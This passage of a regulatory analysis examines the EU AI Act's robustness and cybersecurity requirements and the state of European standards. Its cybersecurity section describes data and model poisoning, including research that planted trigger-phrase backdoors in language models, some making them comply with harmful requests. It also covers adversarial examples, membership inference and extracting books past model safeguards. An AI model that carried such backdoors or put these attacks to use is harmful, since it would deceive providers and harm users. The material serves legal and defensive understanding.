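Guarantees are harder to obtain for large language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified properties of single attention layers in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, but not of the whole model. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) obtained limited, conservative guarantees of robustness to accidental input changes for certain tasks. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers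 should eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

Verification tools can themselves be wrong. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN gave one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such results. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check. A provider who submits a verification result as evidence should therefore name the tool and version, and preferably confirm the result with a second tool. Proof is not currently possible for a recruitment system built on Gemini, so its provider has to rely on sampling and trials.

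### "Lifecycle", "consistent" and "system"

Nolte and colleagues object that the Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, and that it elsewhere uses "lifetime", which may or may not mean the same as "lifecycle". "Lifetime" might cover only the period of use, while "lifecycle" might run from design to shutdown.

This ambiguity matters less than it first appears because, according to the paper, the Act generally does not apply to systems still in development unless the provider tests them in real-world conditions. Both readings include the years of use, when people can come to harm. ISO/IEC's statistical draft divides the life cycle into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and sets out what to assess at each, but it leaves open who decides when retirement begins. If a provider stops updating its mammogram software and a hospital uses it for another six years, it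 is unclear whether those years belong to the life cycle for which the provider had to design.

The objection to "consistent" is stronger. Researchers often measure consistency by the variance of a metric over time, but Nolte and colleagues point out that some variation is unavoidable and that nobody has said how much is acceptable. Variance also counts improvement as inconsistency. A system whose accuracy rises from 91% to 93%, 95% and 97% has a higher variance than one that stays at 70%, even though patients would prefer the more accurate system.

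A minimum level works better, and ISO/IEC's draft uses one. The provider regularly collects fresh data that represent actual use and checks the system against the same thresholds it had to meet before release, more often where the risk is higher. "Consistent" then means that performance does not fall below the threshold. This definition is usable, but a provider can meet it easily by setting a low threshold.

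Their remaining objection is that the Act regulates systems, while most research tests models. The competition results above, for example, concern single networks. Nolte and colleagues propose assessing each component separately and combining the results, which is necessary but not enough. Suppose a bank's data service reports monthly income and its scoring model expects annual income. Each component passes its own tests, but the combined system understates every applicant's income.

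*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that failures can arise from interactions between components. The team drew up 43 requirements for robustness audits from the research literature and put them to 128 practitioners. They added another, on external components and suppliers, in response to the practitioners' comments, which suggests that practitioners worry about something researchers had largely overlooked.

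The objection therefore applies more to the research than to the Act, which rightly regulates the whole system. Methods for testing whole products do exist. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists stress testing and chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause faults under realistic conditions. The firm whose recruitment tool runs on Gemini cannot inspect the model, but it can cut the connection to it halfway through a shortlist, feed in damaged CVs or switch to a newer version of Gemini. It can then record whether the tool stops safely or ranks the candidates anyway.

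## Cybersecurity: resilience to deliberate attack

Article 15(5) of the AI Act deals with deliberate attempts to make a system fail, which robustness tests do not cover.

### What Article 15(5) requires

Under the text published by the European Commission, a high-risk system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

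The list grew while the law was being negotiated. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, quotes a draft that named only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and asked providers to "prevent and control for" them. The final text also requires providers to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, evidently because the legislators expected some to succeed.

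The duty covers more than attacks specific to AI. Recital 76 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also mentions attacks on the system's other digital assets and the underlying computer infrastructure. Suppose a hacker steals an administrator's password and raises the maximum default risk that a bank's lending software accepts from 12% to 20%. The model is unchanged, but the software now approves loans that the bank meant to refuse.

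### Five classes of attack and weakness

The Act gives each class only a few words. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard that went out for comment in May 2026, defines them more fully. In outline, they differ as follows:

| Class | Target | Stage | What the attacker needs | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | Before or during training | A way to add or change some of the data | Hidden or biased behaviour |
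| Model poisoning | A pre-trained component | Before the provider builds on it | Access to the component or its supply chain | A weakness the provider installs unknowingly |
| Adversarial examples | The model's input | Use | A way to influence the input; knowledge of the model helps | A wrong output in a case the attacker chooses |
| Confidentiality attacks | Training data, the model or its instructions | Mostly use | Often just repeated access to the outputs | Exposure of personal data or trade secrets |
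| Model flaws | Design, configuration or implementation | Any | Knowledge of the flaw | Depends on the flaw |

### Data poisoning

Some poisoning lowers a model's overall performance, which tests may reveal. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. For example, a recruitment tool might have a backdoor that gives top marks to any CV mentioning a certain invented award. If none of the provider's 2,000 test CVs mentions the award, the backdoor will not affect the declared accuracy.

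*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionately more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

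An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for models of every size, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Some earlier work had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, which for the largest model would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. Few attackers could plant that many, but one person could create 250 web pages.

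A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model may fine-tune that model, which means training it further on the firm's own examples. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on data with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, so a provider cannot rely on adding clean data to prevent the attack.

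The study does not show that 250 documents would compromise a current commercial model. Its largest model was small by today's standards, and the backdoors it tested were simple. It did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and it describes earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on clean text.

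Systems that keep learning after release are more exposed, because attackers can keep supplying data. Bezombes and colleagues warn that checking the quality of incoming data in real time is very difficult. In the earlier lending example, borrowers could repay small loans only to teach the system that people with a certain profile are safe to lend to.

### Model poisoning

In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a component that the provider did not make. For example, a maker of mammogram software might download a free image model and train it further, unaware that somebody had planted a backdoor in it. The file could also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when the firm opens it.

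The firm may get little help from the supplier, because Article 25 exempts suppliers of most free, open-source components from the duty to assist. The firm would then have to check the image model on its own, and ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss a backdoor.

The same attack can be data poisoning for one provider and model poisoning for another. If somebody plants a backdoor in Gemini by poisoning web pages that Google uses to train it, Google faces data poisoning. A firm that builds its recruitment tool on Gemini faces model poisoning, because it receives the backdoor inside a pre-trained component, and it cannot inspect the data that caused it.

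CEN-CENELEC's draft also applies the term "data poisoning" to data that a system retrieves while in use, whereas the Act refers only to the training data set. For example, a recruitment tool might look up qualifications in a database. Under the draft, a fraudster who added a fake university to that database would be poisoning data, even though the model never trained on it.

### Adversarial examples

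An adversarial example is an input designed to make the model err. The change to the original input can be too small for a person to notice, as a simple classifier shows. The classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values of a small colour image by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, it reports a pedestrian.

Suppose every value in the image rises or falls by two brightness levels at random. Each change moves the total by 0.02, but most of the changes cancel out, so the typical shift is 0.02 × √3,072, or about 1.1. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all move the total in the same direction, shifting it by 0.02 × 3,072, or about 61. The attacker can therefore always hide the pedestrian in an image whose total is 20 above the threshold, which random noise will practically never do.

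Neural networks are more complicated, but they can also add up many small effects in this way. So if a provider tries 3,000 random changes without a failure, the result is some evidence of robustness but very little evidence of security.

The 2026 verification competition described in the previous section shows that image models remain vulnerable to attack. The figures for the standard CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 imply that the winning tool turned a correct answer into a wrong one for about 20% of all images. The network also misclassified some unaltered images, so an attacker could obtain a wrong answer on at least 63% of all images. At ε = 2/255, the figure is about 27%.

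These figures do not transfer directly to a mammogram reader. The images are tiny, and training a network so that its robustness is easier to prove can reduce its accuracy. The calculation also assumes an attacker who can set every pixel exactly. Somebody standing in front of a camera cannot do that, but could use a printed pattern or a sticker. This changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a guarantee for small changes to every pixel does not cover it. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines an adversarial example by its "small perturbation", but the Act sets no limit on the size of the change.

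Keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection, because attackers can develop their methods on a similar model or learn from the system's answers. They can also attack language models through prompt injection (covered in a later section), by placing instructions in text that the model will read.

### Confidentiality attacks

The opening sentence of Article 15(5) concerns attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Extracting personal data from a model alters none of these, so confidentiality attacks fit that sentence badly, although the list that follows names them. Recital 76 fills the gap by adding attempts to compromise a system's "security properties", which include keeping information confidential.

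In one such attack, membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Suppose a firm trains software to predict how breast cancer progresses, using only the records of 1,000 patients with the disease. Anyone who learns that a woman's record was in the training data also learns that she had breast cancer.

An attacker's average accuracy is a poor measure of this danger. Suppose an attacker tests those 1,000 patients and 1,000 other women, names 20 of the 2,000 as patients, and is right about 19. If we count everyone else as a guess of "not a patient", the attacker is right in 1,018 cases out of 2,000, or 50.9%. This is barely better than chance, even though 19 women have lost their privacy.

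Other attacks recover training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, prompted four commercial models to continue passages from published books. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, even though the researchers did not try to bypass its safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced entire books once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue. Newer models have since replaced all of these. A single CV in a provider's fine-tuning data might be much harder to extract than a famous novel, because passages from the novel appear on many web pages.

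An attacker may also try to copy the model. A competitor could request thousands of decisions from a credit-scoring system and use them to train a model that behaves much like it. A fraudster could use such a copy to search for adversarial examples without sending the bank any suspicious applications.

### Model flaws

The last item on the list, "model flaws", is the vaguest, as Nolte and colleagues point out. It refers to a weakness that an attacker could exploit, while the other four items are types of attack. A broad reading of the term would make the rest of the list unnecessary, because adversarial examples, for instance, also exploit flaws in the model.

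CEN-CENELEC narrows "model flaw" to a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that somebody exploits to compromise the system. A note adds that such flaws exist whether or not anybody attacks. For example, a chest X-ray model might have learned to recognise which hospital an image came from instead of signs of disease. This is a robustness problem when the hospital buys a new machine, and it becomes a security problem when somebody adds one hospital's markings to an image to get the diagnosis they want.

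### Defences outside the model

No known method makes a large model reliably resistant to all these attacks. If Article 15(5) required every model to be secure on its own, few providers could comply.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, took a more practical view while the Act was still a proposal. According to its report *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), the requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to its components. The provider should assess security risks based on the system's design and combine established security practices with AI-specific controls. A system with a vulnerable model can therefore comply if other measures effectively reduce the risk.

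Suppose a lift uses a camera and a model to stop its doors closing on people, and a certain sticker on the camera always prevents the model from recognising a person. The lift also has an infrared beam across the doorway, which holds the doors open when somebody breaks it but fails once in 1,000 times. The sticker does not affect the beam, so the doors would close on one person in 1,000 instead of on everybody. A second camera running a similar model would add much less protection, because the same sticker might defeat both.

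The final wording of Article 15(5) supports this reading, because detecting an attack, responding to it and limiting the damage are mostly jobs for the rest of the system and the people who run it. The principle also means that securing the model is not enough if the server is badly protected.

But the Joint Research Centre adds that measures elsewhere in the system may not always make up for a weak model, and that compliance may be impossible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies. A recruitment tool that reads free text from strangers could be one of them. No simple sensor, such as an infrared beam, can check the tool's assessment of a CV. A recruiter could reread every application, but then the tool would save little work.

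The Act requires solutions "appropriate" to the risks, so the argument that the best available ones must be enough is weak. The best available defence can still leave too much risk for a system that decides who gets a job, and the provider could not then lawfully sell the tool for that purpose. The report is not binding, however, and no court has yet ruled on the point.

### Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

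Researchers often treat resistance to attack as a kind of robustness, called adversarial robustness. ENISA's report likewise describes cybersecurity as one aspect of robustness. The Act separates the two, and Nolte and colleagues distinguish them by intent, reading Article 15(4) as covering accidents and Article 15(5) as covering deliberate interference.

This is hard to reconcile with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which defines cybersecurity as protecting systems, their users and other people against cyber threats. A cyber threat is "any potential circumstance, event or action" that could harm them, which includes a flood in a server room. Certification schemes under the Act must protect data against "accidental or unauthorised" loss and alteration. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European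 Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in January, would replace the Act, so this framework may change.

The distinction between accidents and attacks has little effect on fines, since a provider that fails either duty has breached Article 15. It has more effect on how much a provider must do. The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Taken literally, this demands more effort against accidents than against attacks, which the legislators can hardly have intended. The distinction also determines which standard applies, because separate drafts cover robustness and cybersecurity. If a provider assigns them to separate teams, each team could assume that a particular failure is the other's responsibility.

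### A scratch and a sticker

Suppose a scratch on the lift camera's lens stops the software from recognising people, and a vandal's sticker on another lift's camera lens has the same effect. The scratch falls under Article 15(4) and the sticker under Article 15(5), although the model receives the same image and makes the same mistake. If a child had put the sticker there without trying to affect the doors, the case would probably fall under Article 15(4).

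Nobody could distinguish a scratched lens from a sticker using the camera's images alone. But the provider designs the lift before either occurs, so it has to prepare for both, and the infrared beam protects against both.

Tests for accidents and attacks have to differ, however. Suppose one in every 10,000 possible marks on the lens makes the software fail. A test with 3,000 random marks would find no failures about 74% of the time. A 0.01% chance of failure from a random scratch may be acceptable, but a vandal who discovers one of the harmful marks can use it on every lift that runs the same software.

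### Data corrupted by mistake

If a hospital clerk preparing mammograms for training accidentally shifts a spreadsheet column and labels 300 cancers as healthy, the AI Act treats this as an error, which concerns robustness and the data quality rules in Article 10. If somebody changed the same labels to sabotage the software, it would be data poisoning. The Cybersecurity Act's broader definition of cybersecurity covers both cases.

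Bezombes and colleagues recommend tracing where data came from and checking its quality to guard against both deliberate and accidental mislabelling. Comparing the labels with biopsy results would catch a clerk's mistake as well as crude sabotage.

A careful attacker would change far fewer labels, and only on images with some inconspicuous mark, so a spot check would probably miss them. A password keeps strangers out of the spreadsheet but not the clerk, who is supposed to edit it. The provider therefore needs both kinds of protection, even though the resulting error may be the same.

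### The authorised user

People who want to manipulate a system usually lack permission to use it, but an insider can have both the permission and the intent. For example, a bank employee who is allowed to enter loan applications might find that an odd combination of entries makes the scoring model approve almost anyone, and use it for a friend. It is unclear whether that employee is an "unauthorised third party".

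Read literally, "unauthorised third parties" probably does not include an employee of the deployer who has a valid login. "Third party" normally means somebody outside the organisations concerned. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, excludes people authorised to process data under a company's direct authority from the term. A strict reading also provides certainty, which matters when the fine can reach €15 million.

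Related texts are inconsistent. Recital 76 refers to "malicious" third parties, which would fit the employee's motives, but the European Commission's *Recital 77* page returns to "unauthorised" ones. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU-hosted training course Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection, defines cybersecurity as protection from deliberate interference "by external actors", but then gives disgruntled employees as its first example.

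The better test is whether the person had permission for the act. CEN-CENELEC's draft counts "unauthorized use" of an asset as an attack, and the Cybersecurity Act requires certification schemes to limit authorised people to what their access rights cover. The list in Article 15(5) supports this reading because it includes adversarial examples, which usually arrive through a channel that the system accepts, often from people who are entitled to use it. If a valid login made someone "authorised" for every purpose, a loan applicant could attack the scoring model through the bank's website without falling under the provision.

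This reading clearly covers the applicant, who belongs to neither the provider nor the bank. Whether it covers the employee is doubtful, because the term "third party" is still in the text. One could argue that employees who defy their employer's instructions for their own ends act outside its authority, and so are third parties for that act. A court might accept this argument, but the wording does not require it to.

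An attempt to influence a system counts as an attack under Article 15(5) only if it exploits a vulnerability of the system. An applicant who closes unused credit cards because doing so raises their credit score has given the bank true information. An applicant who invents a salary has committed fraud, but the lie could also have fooled a human loan officer. Only an applicant who finds entries that the model misreads exploits such a vulnerability.

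Even if a court took the narrow view of "third party", the provider would still have to account for the bank employee. Article 15(4) covers errors that arise from a system's interaction with people, and Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which clearly includes staff approving loans for their friends.

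## What level is appropriate, and who decides

The AI Act sets no specific minimum level of accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. The provider must work out the appropriate level from the system's intended purpose, the state of the art and the risk that remains after its safety measures, and be able to justify it to an authority. European standards should eventually help, but the two that cover accuracy and robustness are at an early stage.

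### Purpose and the state of the art

Under Article 8, a provider must take account of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The purpose determines how much harm an error does, which can range from a job applicant losing an interview to an emergency caller dying because the system ranked them too low. A provider can narrow the purpose to something its system does well, for example by selling mammogram software only for use with five named X-ray machines.

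The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, defines the state of the art as the stage of technical capability based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), this means generally accepted good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental.

In the British screening trial described earlier, Google's mammography system found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%. Suppose a rival product finds 46% of cancers on the same images, with as many false alarms as Google's. It finds more cancers than the human reader, but 8 fewer in every 100 than Google's system. One trial probably does not make 54% the accepted standard. But if several products reached that level in ordinary use, the rival's 46% would be hard to defend, even though neither the law nor the product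 had changed. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes the same point about bias: a bias that nobody can remove today may become unacceptable once a method for removing it is established.

Matching the competition is not always enough, because Article 9 separately requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Teichmann's article is inconsistent on this. He writes in one passage that a provider should not deploy a system if the best available measures still leave an unacceptable risk, but in another that the provider might argue that a risk nobody knows how to reduce is acceptable until a solution emerges. The first view fits Article 9 better, because the second would let an entire industry sell dangerous products if they were all equally dangerous.

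It is also unclear how much weight providers may give to cost. Teichmann reads the Act using a principle from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company to take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The preamble's call for "proportionate" measures supports this reading. But Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", and does not mention cost. A provider that leaves out an effective measure only because it is expensive therefore takes a legal risk.

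### From acceptable risk to a figure

Return to the lift whose doors a camera and an infrared beam keep from closing on people. Suppose the manufacturer will accept at most one serious injury for every 100 million times the doors start to close on somebody. The beam fails once in 1,000 times, and one in 100 people hit by the doors is seriously hurt. Let p be the share of people the camera software misses. If the camera and the beam fail independently, the manufacturer needs

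p × 1/1,000 × 1/100 ≤ 1/100,000,000,

which gives p ≤ 1/1,000. The software must therefore recognise at least 99.9% of people. About 3,000 representative tests without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. Without the beam, the software would have to recognise 99.9999% of people, and the manufacturer would need about 3 million tests.

The required percentage follows by arithmetic from the rate of serious injury the manufacturer is willing to accept. If that rate were one in 10 million, the manufacturer would need only 99%. Neither the Act nor prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, sets the rate. The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It makes management responsible for the policy for setting those criteria, so the managers of the company that sells the lift would decide how many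 injuries are acceptable.

Arithmetic is less useful for fundamental rights, which the draft also covers. Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists 65% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women. The provider cannot use an injury rate to decide whether a gap of five percentage points is acceptable. Teichmann notes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for such harms, and argues that systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable because it conflicts with the right to non-discrimination. This argument rules out the worst systems, but does not settle whether a small gap that might be due to chance is acceptable.

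Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy and robustness. These would only partly help in deciding what level is appropriate. An employer could use a common test to see that one recruitment tool makes fewer errors than another, but somebody would still have to decide how many errors are too many.

### Trading accuracy for robustness

A provider may not be able to raise accuracy and robustness together. Of two standard-width networks in the 2026 verification competition, the one tested against changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, while the one tested against changes four times as large classified only 57.2% correctly. The competition was meant to compare verification tools, so this is not a controlled measurement of the trade-off, and other ways of training a network to be robust may reduce accuracy less.

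The choice can be difficult even when the loss is small. Suppose a firm has two versions of its mammogram software:

| | Cancers found per 100, old machine | Cancers found per 100, new machine |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 66 | 50 |
| Version B | 62 | 60 |

If a share x of women with cancer are examined on new machines, version A finds 66 − 16x cancers per 100 and version B finds 62 − 2x. Version B is better when x is above 4/14, or about 29%, so a hospital that has just bought new machines should want version B, and one that plans to keep its old machines should want A.

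Article 9 lets the provider make this trade-off, because providers must consider how the Act's requirements interact and achieve an "appropriate balance" between them. Without that balance, Article 15(4), which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", would favour version B even in a country with no new machines. But the balance has limits, because Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of each property. If finding 50 cancers in 100 is unacceptable, the provider cannot make up for it by finding more on the old machines.

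The firm does not know which machines each hospital will use, and it may have a commercial interest in offering the version with the best headline figure. It could offer both versions, or at least declare all four numbers, so that each hospital can choose.

### How a harmonised standard is made

A harmonised standard could replace some of this private judgement with a common answer. The process has six steps:

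1. **Request.** The Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard. It sent its first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC in 2023 and replaced it in 2025 to match the final Act.
2. **Drafting.** Experts appointed by national standards bodies write the text in a committee called JTC 21. Commission officials attend and advise, but do not draft or vote.
3. **Public enquiry.** National standards bodies publish the draft, and have 12 weeks to vote and send comments. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner and liaison organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation, that can also comment.
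4. **Formal vote.** The national bodies vote on the revised text.
5. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request.
6. **Citation.** The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. Only then does the standard give a presumption of conformity.

Even after citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object formally, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

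The European Commission described its checklist for the fifth step in a letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The checklist requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests to be reproducible. It is doubtful whether prEN 18228 meets the first condition, since two lift manufacturers could follow it and accept injury rates that differ by a factor of ten. The draft's supporters could reply that a choice is not arbitrary if the provider has to justify it with objective evidence. The Commission will have to settle this before it cites the standard.

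### Where the standards stand

EN 18286 is the only relevant standard that has completed all six steps. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning the company's procedures for things such as design, testing and documentation. The national bodies' vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication in July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the citation took effect on 14 October. A company can follow EN 18286 perfectly and still sell an inaccurate system, because the presumption covers the company's procedures and not the system's performance.

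The enquiries on risk management and cybersecurity ran until 30 July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the results. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed three parts of the prEN 18229 series, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and none on accuracy or robustness. DIN, the German standards body, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 for accuracy on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, and the same date for robustness.

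| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July, cited in October | Yes, for Article 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry closed on 30 July | None yet |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry closed on 30 July | None yet |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August | None yet |
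| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August | None yet |

EN 18286 took two years to go from project approval, in October 2024, to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the accuracy and robustness standards in August 2028, eight months after the rules start for recruitment and credit-scoring systems. The Commission first asked for standards on both subjects in 2023, so the experts are not starting from scratch and may be faster this time. They could also be slower, because agreeing how to test the accuracy of everything from lifts to loan decisions is probably harder than agreeing how a company should organise its paperwork.

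To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC asked in October 2025 for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they allowed the committee to skip the formal vote when the enquiry result is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target, which the accuracy and robustness standards will miss. If the committee skips the vote, it will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, so the Commission could cite a text with a serious gap that a consumer group had already pointed out. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

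### What providers can use in the meantime

Harmonised standards are voluntary. Without one, a provider has to show directly that its system meets Article 15, and Annex IV requires it to describe in detail the solutions it used instead. The mammogram firm might record which human readers and rival products it compared its software with, what rate of missed cancers it considers acceptable and why, and how it chose between versions A and B. It can also use the draft European standards and the ISO/IEC documents on measuring accuracy and robustness. These help show good practice but give no presumption of conformity.

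Some existing AI standards are not good substitutes. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and found it unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. For similar reasons, prEN 18228 excludes risks to the organisation itself. For example, a bank's assessment of how much money it could lose through a bad scoring model would not cover the model's effects on applicants.

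Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications if the standards organisations deliver late or their standards do not adequately protect fundamental rights. These are technical requirements issued by the Commission itself, and they give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment. Guidance would be useful, but it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission's plan also deals better with inadequate standards than with missing ones, and missing standards are the more likely problem for accuracy and robustness in December 2027.

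### The dispute over delegation

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI standards are made. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and that the public should be able to see who the experts work for and read the minutes of their meetings.

The European Commission's first argument for leaving technical detail to standards, as the EU has done since 1985, is that the work needs expertise. Turning a legal requirement into a test takes people who have built such systems, and many of them work for the companies that will have to pass the test. The Commission bars people with conflicts of interest from its own expert groups, but the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude AI providers altogether. Standards are also more flexible, because a committee can revise them without reopening the law. If Parliament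 had written a minimum accuracy for mammogram software into the Act in 2024, the figure might already be too low.

These are good reasons to let engineers decide how to measure overlap between two boxes in an image, but much weaker reasons to let them decide how often a recruitment tool may wrongly reject a qualified woman. The second decision is a value judgement, and experience building recruitment tools gives engineers no special authority to make it.

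Who sits on the committee therefore matters, but outsiders cannot easily find out. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This does not refute the complaint, because an independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission has no official statistics, and the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also restricts experts from revealing each other's affiliations.

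The number of experts may not be the best measure of influence, since national standards bodies cast the votes. Civil society has some influence on the drafting. The consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and an organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk management. But the EU gives ANEC only about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards for all products, from toys to AI, and the trade unions receive €366,000. The Commission acknowledges that even with EU money, such groups struggle with the length and cost of the process.

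Access to the standards is also a problem, because standards organisations sell them. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must therefore disclose such standards. On this reasoning, anyone should be able to ask the Commission for EN 18286, although shops still sell it.

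The Court did not decide whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effects, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It adds that anybody can comment during the public enquiry. Within the scope of the ruling, the legal argument is sound. But someone who sees only the finished standard does not learn which options the committee rejected or who opposed them.

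The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission, according to the case record for the European Commission (2026) reply. The Ombudsman still wanted a more open process, and two days later published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Critics fear that private committees will make value judgements for the public. More openness would not fully answer them, because the committee has so far declined to decide the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable. Under prEN 18228, each provider decides that for itself. If the Commission cites the standard in its present form, a provider that follows the prescribed procedure will be presumed to comply with the parts of Article 9 that the standard covers, and an authority that thinks the accepted risk is too high will have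 to prove its case.

A better arrangement would separate measurement from the choice of limits. JTC 21 could define how to measure the gap between how often a recruitment tool shortlists qualified men and qualified women, and how many candidates a test needs. The Commission could then set the largest acceptable gap in a common specification, after a public consultation and a vote by member states on the text. This would be slow, and for many uses nobody yet knows enough to choose a sensible number. But companies have used automated systems for recruitment and credit scoring for years, so there is probably enough experience to start with those uses.

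## What the draft European cybersecurity standard requires

CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282 to give providers a procedure for meeting Article 15(5). A provider would determine the circumstances in which its system operates, identify vulnerabilities and threats, assess the risks, choose measures, test them and document the results. The May 2026 draft went through public enquiry this summer, and iTeh Standards lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

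The free sample of the draft contains only the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and some of the definitions. It shows which subjects the requirements cover, but not how strict they are. DIN sells the full text for €149.80 or more.

### Four principles and a large exclusion

The introduction sets out four principles for applying the draft:

1. It applies to high-risk AI systems, and providers of other AI systems can also use it.
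2. It covers security risks specific to AI. It complements conventional cybersecurity and does not replace requirements on matters such as data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights.
3. Security techniques for AI are still developing. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation.
4. Nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. The draft aims at proportionate protection in line with the state of the art, and does not guarantee resistance to every attack.

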